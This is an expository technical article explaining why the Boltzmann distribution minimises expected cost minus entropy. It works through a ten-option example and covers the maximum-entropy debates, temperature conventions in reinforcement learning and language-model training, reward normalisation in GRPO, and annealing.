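# The Boltzmann distribution as a training target: trading reward against entropy

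## The distribution, its cost function and its temperature

The Boltzmann distribution is a probability distribution in which cheap outcomes are likely and expensive ones exponentially less so. If x is an outcome and G(x) is its cost, the probability of x is

p(x) = exp(−βG(x)) / Z,

where β is a positive number, the inverse temperature, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add to one. Physicists have used the formula since the nineteenth century to describe how molecules share energy. In machine learning it answers a different question. Suppose a designer trains a learner to keep the expected cost of its choices low, and also gives it credit for keeping those choices varied. One distribution over choices is then better than every other, and it is this one. That makes the Boltzmann distribution a target for training.

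Physicists also call the Boltzmann distribution the Gibbs distribution or the canonical ensemble. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from numerical rewards, researchers call it a softmax or Boltzmann policy, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The formula requires only a number for each outcome, its cost, and a finite Z. An outcome can be a molecule's state, a robot's movement, an image or a chatbot's reply, and the cost can be energy, fuel, or minus the score that a grader gives the reply.

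### Ten options

Suppose a learner must pick one of ten options, one with G = 0 and nine with G = 2. At β = 1, the good option gets weight exp(0) = 1 and each of the others gets exp(−2), about 0.135. The weights add up to 1 + 9e⁻², about 2.22. This sum is Z, which physicists call the partition function. Dividing each weight by Z gives the good option a probability of about 0.45 and each of the others about 0.06.

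The good option is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as any one bad option. That ratio depends only on the difference in cost, so adding the same constant to every G changes Z but not the probabilities. The learner still picks a bad option more often than the good one, because the nine bad options have a combined probability of 0.55.

The temperature is T = 1/β. A high temperature flattens the distribution, and a low one concentrates it on the outcomes with the lowest cost. Because β enters the formula only through the product βG, doubling every cost and halving β leaves the distribution unchanged, so a temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the costs. To deal with this, *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), a statistical-physics treatment of systems built on language models, divides its penalty coefficient by the overall scale of the reward and uses the ratio. *Unified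 Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns image generators and robot controllers, instead standardises the rewards within each group of samples before multiplying them by β.

### Entropy, divergence and the signs

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

S(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and largest when all outcomes are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of their number. For ten options the maximum is log 10 ≈ 2.30. The Boltzmann distribution of the example has entropy 1.89, about what an even choice among six or seven options would have.

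The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

KL(q‖p) measures how much worse, on average per sample, p predicts data from q than q itself does. It is never negative and is zero only when q and p are the same. The order of the arguments matters. If q gives each of the ten options equal probability and p is the Boltzmann distribution at β = 1, KL(q‖p) is 0.29 and KL(p‖q) is 0.41. When p is a target and q is a learner, researchers call KL(q‖p) the reverse divergence and KL(p‖q) the forward divergence.

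The 0.41 is also the gap between the maximum entropy, 2.30, and the entropy of the Boltzmann distribution, 1.89. In general, the entropy of a distribution over n outcomes is log n minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalizing that divergence. Language-model training usually replaces the uniform distribution with an existing model, the reference π0. For a reward r(x), the ideal solution is then proportional to π0(x) exp(r(x)/T), the tilted distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* treats the entropy version as the special case in which the reference is uniform.

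The signs cause a good deal of confusion. Write E_q[G] for the average cost when outcomes come from q. The quantity to minimise is

L(q) = βE_q[G] − S(q).

Entropy carries a minus sign because the designer wants more of it. Most of machine learning prefers rewards to costs, and the reward is simply r = −G. Multiplying L by −T turns the problem into maximising

E_q[r] + T·S(q).

Minimising cost minus entropy is therefore the same problem as maximising reward plus entropy. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) makes the same translation between control theory and reinforcement learning, with negative reward as the cost. In the second form, T is the amount of expected reward worth giving up for one more unit of entropy. Multiplying L by T gives E_q[G] − T·S(q), which physicists call the free energy.

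The ten options show the trade at β = 1, where lower values of L are better:

| Learner's behaviour | Expected cost | Entropy | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the good option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among all ten | 1.80 | 2.30 | −0.50 |
| Follows the Boltzmann distribution | 1.10 | 1.89 | −0.80 |

No other distribution has a cost below −0.80. If the entropy term mistakenly had a plus sign, the first row would have the lowest cost, and minimizing the cost would not encourage varied choices.

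### From gases to learning agents

Ludwig Boltzmann published the distribution in 1868, in work on gases, and in 1877 he derived it by counting. *Translation of Ludwig Boltzmann's Paper* (Sharp and Matschinsky, 2015) gives the 1877 argument in English. In Boltzmann's small example, seven molecules share seven equal units of energy. The units can be divided in 1,716 ways, which fall into 15 patterns. Only one way gives each molecule one unit, and seven ways give all the units to a single molecule. The pattern with the most arrangements, 420, has three molecules with no energy, two with one unit, one with two units and one with three, so the number of molecules already tends to fall as the energy rises.

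*Principles of maximum entropy and maximum caliber in statistical physics* (Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) shows that, for large numbers of molecules, the logarithm of the number of arrangements becomes proportional to the entropy, −Σ p log p. The pattern with the most arrangements for a given average energy is therefore the one with the most entropy, and solving for it gives the exponential formula. Boltzmann had to assume that particles can exchange energy, but he did not have to specify how.

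J. Willard Gibbs derived the same formula differently in 1902. He considered an imaginary collection of whole systems, called an ensemble, instead of the molecules inside one gas. If a system consists of two separate parts, their energies add, and Gibbs wanted their probabilities to multiply. Only the exponential function turns sums into products. He also observed that his theorems about which distribution minimises which quantity would still hold if some other function of the system's state replaced the energy, so G need not be a physical quantity.

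In 1948, while studying telecommunication lines, Claude Shannon set out the properties a measure of uncertainty should have. It should change continuously with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and add up consistently when someone splits a choice into stages. Only −Σ p log p, up to a constant factor, meets these requirements. Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, tells how the physicist Edwin Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and was stunned by it. In 1957 Jaynes used it to recast statistical physics as inference. When a physicist knows only the average energy of a system, many distributions fit. Jaynes advised choosing the one with the greatest entropy, since any other would assume something the physicist does not know. This again gives the Boltzmann distribution, but without any account of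 how molecules move.

The physicist George Uhlenbeck objected to this view, arguing that entropy is measured with thermometers and calorimeters and so cannot depend on how ignorant a particular person is. Pressé and colleagues describe a later defence, by Shore and Johnson in 1980, that does not appeal to ignorance. Shore and Johnson required any method of inference to be self-consistent (for example, separate data about two independent systems should lead to independent distributions) and derived entropy maximisation from such requirements. Csiszár criticised their axioms. The dispute is about whether nature, or a careful reasoner, has to follow the distribution. When a designer chooses to include an entropy term in a training objective, the distribution follows mathematically from that objective, though whether the objective was a wise choice remains open.

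Jaynes fixed the average cost and maximised entropy, whereas the training objective L combines cost and entropy in one sum. *Statistical Analogues of Thermodynamic Extremum Principles* shows that an essentially unconstrained minimisation can replace the constrained maximisation. The inverse temperature β links the two problems, because each attainable average cost below that of the even choice corresponds to one positive value of β. In the ten-option example, fixing the average cost at 1.10 is equivalent to setting β = 1.

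In 2004 Wolpert, Bieniawski and Bandari, in *Distributed Control by Lagrangian Steepest Descent*, put this machinery to work in engineering. Their designer has many agents, each choosing its own move at random, and wants the combined moves to have low cost. The designer names a value γ for the expected cost, steers the agents towards the distribution of greatest entropy that achieves it, then names a lower value and repeats. Because the expected cost falls as β rises, the designer can skip the naming and just raise β step by step. Wolpert and his co-authors call the function to be minimised the maxent Lagrangian and write it as β(E_q[G] − γ) − S(q). For a fixed β and γ it differs from L only by a constant. The Boltzmann distribution is its one minimum over all joint distributions, though agents that choose independently can in general only approximate it. (The paper calls G the "world utility"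 even though smaller values are better.)

### Two tasks that share the formula

Much of the machine-learning literature on Boltzmann distributions concerns a different problem, in which a researcher has data but no cost function. An energy-based model is a neural network that assigns an energy U(x) to each outcome x, giving it a probability proportional to exp(−U(x)). *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) uses this definition for sequences such as sentences. Training adjusts the network until it assigns low energy to real examples and high energy to other outcomes. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) presents such models as a way to learn from unlabeled data, with techniques largely from statistical mechanics.

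The subject here is the reverse problem, in which someone supplies G and the learner has to match it. The learner starts without examples from the target, but it can propose outcomes and observe their costs. From those costs, it has to learn how often to produce each outcome.

With the ten options, the data problem would begin with a record of, say, a thousand picks, about 450 of them the good option and about 61 each of the others. A researcher could infer a cost difference of 2 from these frequencies by assuming that β is 1, since frequencies alone determine only the product βG, up to an added constant. In the learner's problem, the costs are given, and training succeeds if the learner chooses the good option 45% of the time. A bad fit to the data yields a wrong cost function, whereas a learner can miss the target even when the cost function is correct.

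The vocabulary makes this distinction easy to miss. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) represents the learner as an energy-based model, whose energy is minus an action's long-run value divided by the temperature. But the model is trained on reward, so the work belongs to the learner's problem.

### One symbol with opposite meanings

In physics, β is the inverse temperature, 1/(k_B T), where Boltzmann's constant k_B converts degrees into units of energy. Papers on soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method that adds entropy to the reward, and on related methods write the temperature as α, as does *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026). Papers on language models commonly write β for the coefficient of the KL penalty. A larger penalty keeps the model closer to its reference, so their β is a temperature. *GIFT* (2026) instead writes the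 penalty coefficient as λ and identifies 1/λ as the inverse temperature.

From here on, β is the inverse temperature and T = 1/β is the temperature. T replaces both the α of soft actor-critic and the β of language-model papers.

| Quantity | Statistical physics | Soft actor-critic and related methods | Language-model papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome x | state i of a system | action a in state s | response y to prompt x |
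| Cost G | energy E(i) | −Q(s, a), minus the long-run value of the action | −r(x, y) |
| Temperature T | k_B T | α | β, sometimes λ |
| Inverse temperature β | β | 1/α | 1/β or 1/λ |
| Log partition function, log Z | log Z or log Q | V(s)/α | log Z(x) |
| Distribution at infinite temperature | uniform | uniform | reference model π_ref, written π0 here |

The letter Q can also cause confusion, because it denotes the partition function in some physics texts and the value of an action in reinforcement learning.

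Even the last column shows only a tendency. *TMPO* (2026), a method for training image generators on rewards, aims at a distribution proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward and β is the inverse temperature, as in physics. A reader who sees "β = 0.1" in a paper on reward training therefore has to check the formula. For the ten options with a uniform reference, β = 0.1 in the physics convention gives the good option a probability of 0.12, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. In the language-model convention, β = 0.1 is the temperature itself, and the learner misses the good option about twice in a hundred million tries.

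## Why it is the only minimum of cost minus entropy

Two short proofs show that the Boltzmann distribution is the only minimum of L(q) = βE_q[G] − S(q). The first derives the formula using a Lagrange multiplier. The second starts from the formula and rewrites L, which also gives the minimum value and exactly how much higher L is for any other distribution.

### Finding the minimum

Take a finite number of outcomes and write L as a single sum:

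L(q) = Σ q(x) [βG(x) + log q(x)].

The probabilities have to add to one. Lagrange's method deals with this by adding λ(Σ q(x) − 1) to L, where λ is an unknown number called the multiplier, and setting the derivative with respect to each q(x) to zero:

βG(x) + log q(x) + 1 + λ = 0.

Solving for q(x) gives exp(−βG(x)) times exp(−1 − λ). The second factor is the same for every outcome and must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to add to one, so q is the Boltzmann distribution.

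At this solution, βG(x) + log q(x) has the same value for every outcome, so moving a little probability from one outcome to another does not lower L. With the ten options at β = 1, the value is 0 + log 0.451 ≈ −0.80 for the good option and 2 + log 0.061 ≈ −0.80 for each bad one. For a learner that picks evenly, the value is −2.30 for the good option and −0.30 for each bad one, so shifting probability to the good option lowers L, initially at a rate of 2 per unit shifted.

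Convexity shows that the point where the derivative is zero is a minimum, and the only one, which the zero derivative alone does not prove. The function t log t has second derivative 1/t, which is positive, so −S(q) curves upward in every direction. The expected cost is linear, so L curves upward in the same way. If two different distributions shared the lowest value of L, their average would have an even lower value, which is a contradiction. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (Korbel, 2026) uses the same property to show that only one distribution has the greatest entropy for a given average energy. The minimum cannot lie at the edge, where some outcome has probability zero, because the slope of t log t goes to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so giving an excluded outcome a small enough probability always lowers L.

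The argument holds only if the learner can reach every distribution. Wolpert and colleagues point out that when several agents have to choose independently, L is no longer a simple convex function and can have more than one stationary point.

### The exact price of missing it

The other proof takes the logarithm of the Boltzmann formula, log p(x) = −βG(x) − log Z, and solves it for the cost: βG(x) = −log p(x) − log Z. Substituting this into L gives

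L(q) = Σ q(x) [log q(x) − log p(x)] − log Z = KL(q‖p) − log Z.

Only the KL divergence depends on q. It is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so p is the only minimum and the lowest value of L is −log Z. The fact about the divergence has a one-line proof of its own. Since log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1,

−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) (p(x)/q(x) − 1) ≤ 0.

In *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families*, Balsubramani (2025) writes the same identity as a difference between two free energies and interprets the divergence as regret, the part of a model's loss that a better model could have avoided.

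For the ten options at β = 1, log Z is 0.797. Every value of L in the table equals the divergence minus log Z, up to rounding.

| Learner's behaviour | L | KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the good option | 0 | 0.797 |
| Picks evenly among the nine bad options | −0.197 | 0.599 |
| Picks evenly among all ten | −0.503 | 0.294 |
| Picks the good option half the time, otherwise evenly among the rest | −0.792 | 0.005 |
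| Follows the Boltzmann distribution | −0.797 | 0 |

Small errors add very little divergence. Picking the good option 50% of the time instead of 45% adds 0.005. Leaving outcomes out altogether can also add little. If a learner never produces certain outcomes but keeps the others in the right proportions, the divergence is −log of the total probability that p gives to the remaining outcomes. Leaving out one of the nine bad options adds only 0.06. Measured in reward, the loss is T·KL(q‖p), because E_q[r] + T·S(q) equals −T·L(q).

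### A price on entropy or a limit on cost

A designer can fix β in advance and accept whatever expected cost results. Alternatively, the designer can choose an expected cost γ and solve for the β that gives the most varied behaviour with that expected cost. In that case β is a Lagrange multiplier, like λ above, that enforces the constraint on expected cost.

The identity shows when the two approaches agree. Suppose q has expected cost γ, and write p_β for the Boltzmann distribution at inverse temperature β. Then βγ − S(q) = KL(q‖p_β) − log Z(β), and because the divergence cannot be negative,

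S(q) ≤ log Z(β) + βγ.

Each β therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of every distribution that meets the constraint. For the ten options and γ = 1.10, the bound is 2.01 at β = 0.5, 1.89 at β = 1 and 2.35 at β = 2. A distribution reaches the bound only if it equals p_β, so p_β must have expected cost γ, as it does at β = 1. The distribution that minimises L at β = 1 therefore also has the greatest entropy at that expected cost. Balsubramani describes minimising free energy at a fixed temperature and maximising entropy at a fixed energy as dual problems.

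Unless all costs are equal, the expected cost under p_β falls as β rises, so at most one β fits a given γ. For example, an expected cost of 0.5 needs β ≈ 1.65. An expected cost of exactly 1.9 would need a negative β, because it is worse than the cost of picking evenly. If the designer only requires an expected cost of at most 1.9, picking evenly already meets the requirement and β is zero. Always picking the good option gives an expected cost of exactly 0, but no finite β does. Balsubramani excludes such cases by assuming that suitable multipliers exist.

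The approaches give different results if the nine bad options cost 4 instead of 2. With β fixed at 1, the learner picks the good option 86% of the time, up from 45%, and its expected cost falls from 1.10 to 0.57. With the expected cost γ fixed at 1.10, β falls to 0.79 and the learner picks the good option 73% of the time.

### Entropy always has a reference

Both proofs still work if the KL divergence from a reference distribution π0 replaces the entropy term. The quantity to minimise becomes βE_q[G] + KL(q‖π0), and the same substitution turns it into KL(q‖p) − log Z, now with

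p(x) = π0(x) exp(−βG(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(x) exp(−βG(x)).

This is the tilted distribution. A uniform reference over n outcomes gives L plus the constant log n. Other references can change the solution greatly. If π0 gives the good option a probability of 0.01 and each bad one 0.11, the solution at β = 1 gives the good option a probability of only 0.07. The difference in cost still multiplies the odds of the good option by 7.4, but those odds start at 1 to 99. An outcome with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability in the solution at every temperature.

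Plain entropy also has an implicit reference, which depends on how the outcomes are listed. If the designer of the ten-option problem records only "good" or "bad", a learner that maximises reward plus entropy over these two outcomes at β = 1 chooses "good" 88% of the time instead of 45%, although no cost has changed. Korbel gives the correction physicists use for gases, in which an energy level with g distinguishable sublevels gets g times the weight. "Bad" covers nine of the ten options, so giving it nine times the weight restores the 45%.

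On a continuous space, the entropy of a density q is −∫ q(x) log q(x) dx, and its value depends on which coordinate x is used. Suppose a robot crosses a one-metre track at a constant speed between 1 and 2 metres per second, and every speed is equally good. If its software represents the choice as a speed, the uniform distribution over speeds has the greatest entropy, and half of the crossings are slower than 1.5 metres per second. If the software uses the crossing time instead, which is between 0.5 and 1 second, the uniform distribution over times has the greatest entropy, and two thirds of the crossings are slower than 1.5 metres per second.

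Switching from x to a new coordinate y = f(x) divides the density by |f′(x)| and adds E_q[log |f′(x)|] to the entropy. The added term depends on q, so it acts like a change to the cost. The KL divergence doesn't change, because the switch divides q and π0 by the same factor and leaves their ratio the same. Wolpert and colleagues therefore include a reference measure in their definition of entropy, then take that measure to be uniform. Adding an entropy bonus to a continuous control problem means choosing a uniform reference in whatever coordinates the code uses.

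Finally, Z has to be finite. With finitely many outcomes and finite costs it always is. But suppose the outcomes are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and outcome n costs log n. The weights are then n^(−β), and their sum is finite only when β is above 1. At β = 1 or below, L has no minimum at all. The Boltzmann distribution over just the first N outcomes has L = −log Z_N, where Z_N is the sum of the first N weights, and this falls without limit as N grows. The learner can always do better by spreading further out. (On an infinite set the expected cost under p must be finite too, or L(p) is one infinity minus another.)

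If the reference distribution sums to one and costs have a lower limit, Z cannot diverge. Without that limit, rewards can be arbitrarily high, and Z can diverge if the reference produces very high rewards too often.

### Why entropy and not something else

Both proofs depend on using entropy to measure variety. A different measure would give a different distribution. One alternative is 1 − Σ q(x)², the probability that two independent picks differ. With the ten options and β = 1, βE_q[G] minus this measure is smallest when q puts all its probability on the good option.

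In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), Jaynes argued for choosing the distribution of greatest entropy when information is incomplete, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Suppose we know only that the average cost of picks among the ten options is 1.10. A distribution that never picks three of the bad options can match this average, but the information gives no reason to exclude those three. The Boltzmann distribution gives all nine bad options the same probability. Williamson (2024), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, argues that the maximum entropy principle needs generalising before it can handle first-order inductive logic.

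Symmetry alone does not single out entropy, since 1 − Σ q(x)² also treats the nine bad options alike. Jaynes relied on Shannon's proof that only entropy meets certain requirements on a measure of uncertainty. Shore and Johnson's later requirements for consistent inference were weaker than they looked. Korbel recounts that the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink showed they allow a family of measures, which includes entropy and also measures that rank distributions exactly as 1 − Σ q(x)² does.

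A stronger requirement does single out entropy: if someone has separate information about two systems, the inferred joint distribution should treat them as independent. Pressé and colleagues defended this requirement by arguing that any other result adds correlations with no basis in the data. The physicist Constantino Tsallis doubted that it suits strongly correlated systems, and Korbel agrees with those who would not impose it when only separate information is available. The requirement is useful to a designer because, if a task has two unrelated parts whose costs add, exp(−βG) splits into a product, and the best behaviour on one part does not depend on the other.

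Boltzmann's argument rests on counting rather than on ignorance. As Korbel shows, the number of orders in which a record of n picks can occur grows roughly as exp(nS), so when n is large, a small difference in the entropy S produces an enormous ratio between the numbers of orders. Suppose someone makes 1,000 picks among the ten options by pure chance, and the average cost happens to be 1.10. A record in the Boltzmann proportions can occur in roughly 10²⁷ times as many orders as one that leaves out a single bad option and spreads its share over the other eight bad options.

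The counting argument assumes that every sequence is equally likely, and Korbel's review collects cases where the count is different. In one, a process can only move down a ladder of states until it reaches the bottom, where it restarts. Even when it is equally likely to move to any lower state, it visits state i in proportion to 1/i, and the most likely record maximises a quantity other than the entropy of the visits. Repeated samples from a trained model are independent, as the argument requires. But the argument describes what is most likely to happen by chance under a constraint, and a designer still needs a reason to want outputs distributed that way.

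### The dispute over maximum entropy

Critics have attacked Jaynes's principle since the 1970s. The theorem about L holds either way, but the dispute matters to a designer who uses the principle to justify minimising L.

One complaint is that researchers rarely know an expected value. Their data give a sample average, whereas an expected value is a property of the distribution they are trying to find. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, points out that setting the two equal is a separate rule, and that the same data could supply constraints in other ways. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notes *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), finds no basis for this rule in logic or probability theory. His example is random-graph models with two clusters of likely graphs. The observed average can lie between the clusters, and the fitted model then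 almost never produces a graph like the observed one.

Caticha (2012) defends maximum entropy in *Entropic Inference*, but agrees that a sample average is not an expected value and can stand in for one only when the sample is large. He argues that physicists do not need to know the value of the expected energy, only that it is the relevant quantity for a system in thermal equilibrium. This gives them the family of Boltzmann distributions with β left open, and they can then determine β by measuring the temperature with a thermometer.

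Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, instead puts a probability distribution over the unknown multiplier. The result is a mixture of Boltzmann distributions, which is generally not a Boltzmann distribution. Brewer proves that the mixture still has the greatest entropy, but under a constraint that fixes the whole distribution of G instead of its average. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* (2005), a NASA paper, also builds the uncertainty into the method, and rejects as untenable Jaynes's option of treating measured values as exact. None of this affects a designer who fixes β, because the designer then doesn't have to estimate an average.

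A paradox that Friedman and Shimony published in 1971 shows how easy it is to misrepresent ignorance. Caticha presents it with a three-sided die. Someone who knows nothing about the die should give each face a probability of one third. But since the die must have some average, one could instead find the distribution of greatest entropy for each possible average and then average those distributions. Face 2 gets one third if the average is 2 but only 0.27 if it is 1.5 or 2.5, so the result is biased against 2 even though no information about the die was used. In the thermodynamic version, requiring the two descriptions of ignorance to agree makes it certain that the temperature is infinite.

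Caticha answers that the second calculation assumes that the average number of spots is the relevant quantity. Relabeling the faces moves the bias to another face. With no information, the only constraint is that the probabilities add to one. This resolves the paradox, but the result then depends on knowing which quantity is relevant, which Caticha says has to be settled case by case.

The choice of reference is harder to defend. In the robot example, the principle gives no reason to prefer speeds to times. Even a flat reference can build in strong assumptions. Brewer considers 100 unknown quantities, each uniform between 0 and 100, and notes that their mean is then almost certain to be near 50, with a standard deviation of 2.9. Caticha answers that the reference should contain what people have already learned, and that new information should change it as little as possible. This is sensible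 advice, but it means the reference comes from outside the principle. In physics, Boltzmann's postulate supplies the reference by making probability proportional to volume in the space of positions and momenta. A designer has no such postulate, so this objection, unlike the one about unknown averages, applies in full to an entropy bonus.

Shalizi explains the success of the Boltzmann distribution in physics without any principle of inference, so that success need not count in Jaynes's favour. He calls maximum entropy "a short-cut for exact probability calculations under special circumstances". In his explanation, a small system is in contact with a large environment, and their total energy is fixed. The more energy the system has, the less is left for the environment, and the fewer states the environment can be in. The probability of each state of the system is proportional to that number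 of environment states, whose logarithm is the environment's entropy. Because the system is small, this entropy falls almost linearly as the system's energy E rises, so the probability is proportional to exp(−βE), where β is the rate of the fall.

Caticha replies that a judgement made from incomplete information can still be objectively right or wrong, and that only a complete set of relevant constraints guarantees good predictions. He cites Jaynes's test for completeness, which is that if an experiment gives the same result every time, the uncontrolled details must have been irrelevant. But that test applies only after the experiment has succeeded. Shalizi's derivation explains the physics better because it also indicates in advance where the formula should fail, such as when the system is not small compared with its environment.

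## What the temperature changes

A designer who adopts the Boltzmann distribution has to choose β. Raising β lowers both the expected cost and the entropy, at rates set by the variance of the cost.

### How fast the expected cost falls

Differentiating log Z, where Z = Σ exp(−βG(x)), brings down a factor of −G(x) in every term:

d log Z/dβ = −Σ G(x) exp(−βG(x)) / Z = −E[G].

Here E[G] is the expected cost under the Boltzmann distribution itself. Since log p(x) = −βG(x) − log Z, it follows that

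d log p(x)/dβ = E[G] − G(x).

As β rises, an outcome becomes more likely if it costs less than the current average and less likely if it costs more. Multiplying by p(x) gives the derivative of p(x), so the expected cost changes at the rate

dE[G]/dβ = Σ G(x) p(x) (E[G] − G(x)) = E[G]² − E[G²] = −Var(G).

As β increases, the expected cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost. A variance is never negative, so the expected cost cannot rise with β, and it stays constant only if all outcomes have the same cost. For the ten options at β = 1, the variance is 0.99, so raising β by 0.1 should lower the expected cost by about 0.1. The computed value falls from 1.10 to 1.00.

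The entropy is S = βE[G] + log Z, and its derivative with respect to β is −β Var(G). The derivative of E[G] is −Var(G), so dE[G]/dS = 1/β = T. Near the Boltzmann distribution, a small decrease in entropy therefore lowers the expected cost by T times that decrease, the same rate at which the objective trades cost against entropy.

As β increases, outcomes of intermediate cost can gain probability and then lose it. Suppose the designer adds an eleventh option with a cost of 1. Its probability rises from 0.09 at β = 0 to a peak of 0.14 near β = 1.10, then falls to 0.05 at β = 3, because the average cost starts above 1 and ends below it.

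### Both limits

At β = 0, every weight exp(−βG(x)) equals 1, so each of the N outcomes has probability 1/N, whatever its value of G. If the target includes a reference model, the distribution at β = 0 is the reference model's distribution.

For the other limit, multiply every weight by exp(βG_min), where G_min is the lowest cost. This changes no probability. The best outcomes now have weight 1, and every other outcome has weight exp(−β(G(x) − G_min)), which goes to zero as β grows. If k outcomes tie for the lowest cost, each ends up with probability 1/k. (With a reference model, the tied outcomes share the probability in proportion to π0.)

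When T is exactly zero, the objective is the expected reward alone, so any split among the outcomes tied for the highest reward is equally good, including always picking the same one. Any positive T makes the even split best, but the incentive is weak when T is small. With two tied outcomes, always picking one lowers the entropy-adjusted reward by only T log 2 compared with the even split.

The β needed for the learner to pick the best option nearly every time depends on the gap in reward between that option and the next best. If two options differ in reward by 0.01, the better one has a probability of only 0.525 at β = 10, and reaching that level of reliability takes a β of several hundred.

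Wolpert and colleagues derive the variance formula for one agent among several, holding the others' behaviour fixed and using the agent's expected cost for each move. Because that cost has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling at a steady rate, so the variance has to shrink to zero. In the limit, the agent picks only best replies to the others' behaviour.

### Many mediocre options against one good one

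The ten-option example shows how slowly quality can win against numbers:

| β | Good option | Nine bad options together | Expected cost | Variance of cost | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.99 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

At every positive β, the good option is likelier than any single bad one. It is likelier than all nine bad options combined only when 9 exp(−2β) < 1, or β > (ln 9)/2 ≈ 1.10. The variance of the cost peaks at this threshold, so raising β lowers the expected cost fastest there.

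If n outcomes have the same G, their combined weight is n exp(−βG), which equals exp(−β(G − T log n)). Together they have the same weight as a single outcome whose G is lower by T log n. At T = 1, the nine bad options together weigh as much as one option with G = 2 − 2.20 = −0.20, which is slightly more than the good option, which has G = 0.

The effect is much larger when outcomes are long texts. Suppose there is one good answer, every bad answer has a reward 2 lower, and each extra word multiplies the number of bad answers by ten. The crossover then rises by (ln 10)/2 ≈ 1.15 per word, so a 100-word answer needs a β of about 115. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a model can give the correct answer more probability than any single wrong answer and still usually produce a wrong one.

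### What randomising can cost

There is a limit to how much expected cost a given temperature can add. The Boltzmann distribution p minimises E[G] − T·S over all distributions, including the one that always picks the best outcome, which has cost G_min and zero entropy. Therefore

E_p[G] − T·S(p) ≤ G_min,

and since the entropy of N outcomes is at most log N,

E_p[G] − G_min ≤ T·S(p) ≤ T log N.

The bound holds whatever the costs are, but it is often loose. For the ten-option learner at T = 1, the bound on the loss is 2.30 and the actual loss is 1.10. At T = 1/3, the bound is 0.77 and the actual loss is 0.04. A designer who used the bound to keep the loss to at most 0.1 would set T to 0.043, but 0.39 is low enough.

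The bound is very loose for long texts. With 50,000 possible tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model writes) at each of 100 positions, log N is about 1,082. At T = 0.1 the bound on the loss is 108, which is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A reference model can make the bound much tighter. Compared with a learner that always picks the best outcome x*, the loss is then at most T log(1/π0(x*)). If the reference produces the best answer once in a thousand tries, the loss is at most 6.9T, however many other answers exist. Designers can also choose T based on the success rate they want.

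### Rescaling the reward

Since only the product βG matters, multiplying every reward by 5 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 5. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) notes that, for agents that learn with an entropy bonus, the amount of exploration depends on the ratio of the temperature to the reward scale.

Normalising rewards changes the temperature. *FLAG* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method that generates actions with a flow model, uses this effect deliberately. It divides its energy function by an adjustable entropy coefficient and keeps a fixed reference temperature, so the effective temperature is the product of the two. This avoids the numerical instability of tuning two multipliers at once.

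The change is easier to overlook in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training language models. The model answers each prompt several times, and an algorithm scores this group of answers. Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* that GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, σ. Subtracting the mean is harmless because it shifts every reward equally. Dividing by σ turns a penalty coefficient of T into an effective temperature of σT, which varies between prompts because σ does.

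If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, σ is 0.5 on a prompt the model answers correctly half the time and about 0.1 on one it answers correctly once in a hundred tries. The temperature is therefore five times lower on the harder prompt. With T = 1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4 on the easier prompt and by about 23,000 on the harder one. Training changes the success rate and therefore σ, so the target moves as the model learns. Very easy prompts also have a small σ, so the temperature is highest for prompts of medium difficulty.

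### Annealing

Annealing means starting with a low β and raising it in stages, which gradually lowers the temperature. At each stage, the learner starts from the distribution it reached at the previous β. If the learner can represent every distribution, L has only one minimum at each β, so annealing makes the final target easier to find without changing it.

Simulated annealing applies the idea to a search for one good outcome. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a random change to its current outcome. It accepts any change that lowers the energy, and accepts one that raises the energy by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ). If β stays fixed for long enough, and the proposals are symmetric and can reach every outcome, the time spent at each outcome follows the Boltzmann distribution. Raising β slowly then steers the search towards the outcomes with the lowest energy. Starting with a high β can trap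 the search in a mediocre region. If the only way out is a change that raises the energy by 5, the algorithm accepts it about once in 150 proposals at β = 1, but only about twice in a billion at β = 4.

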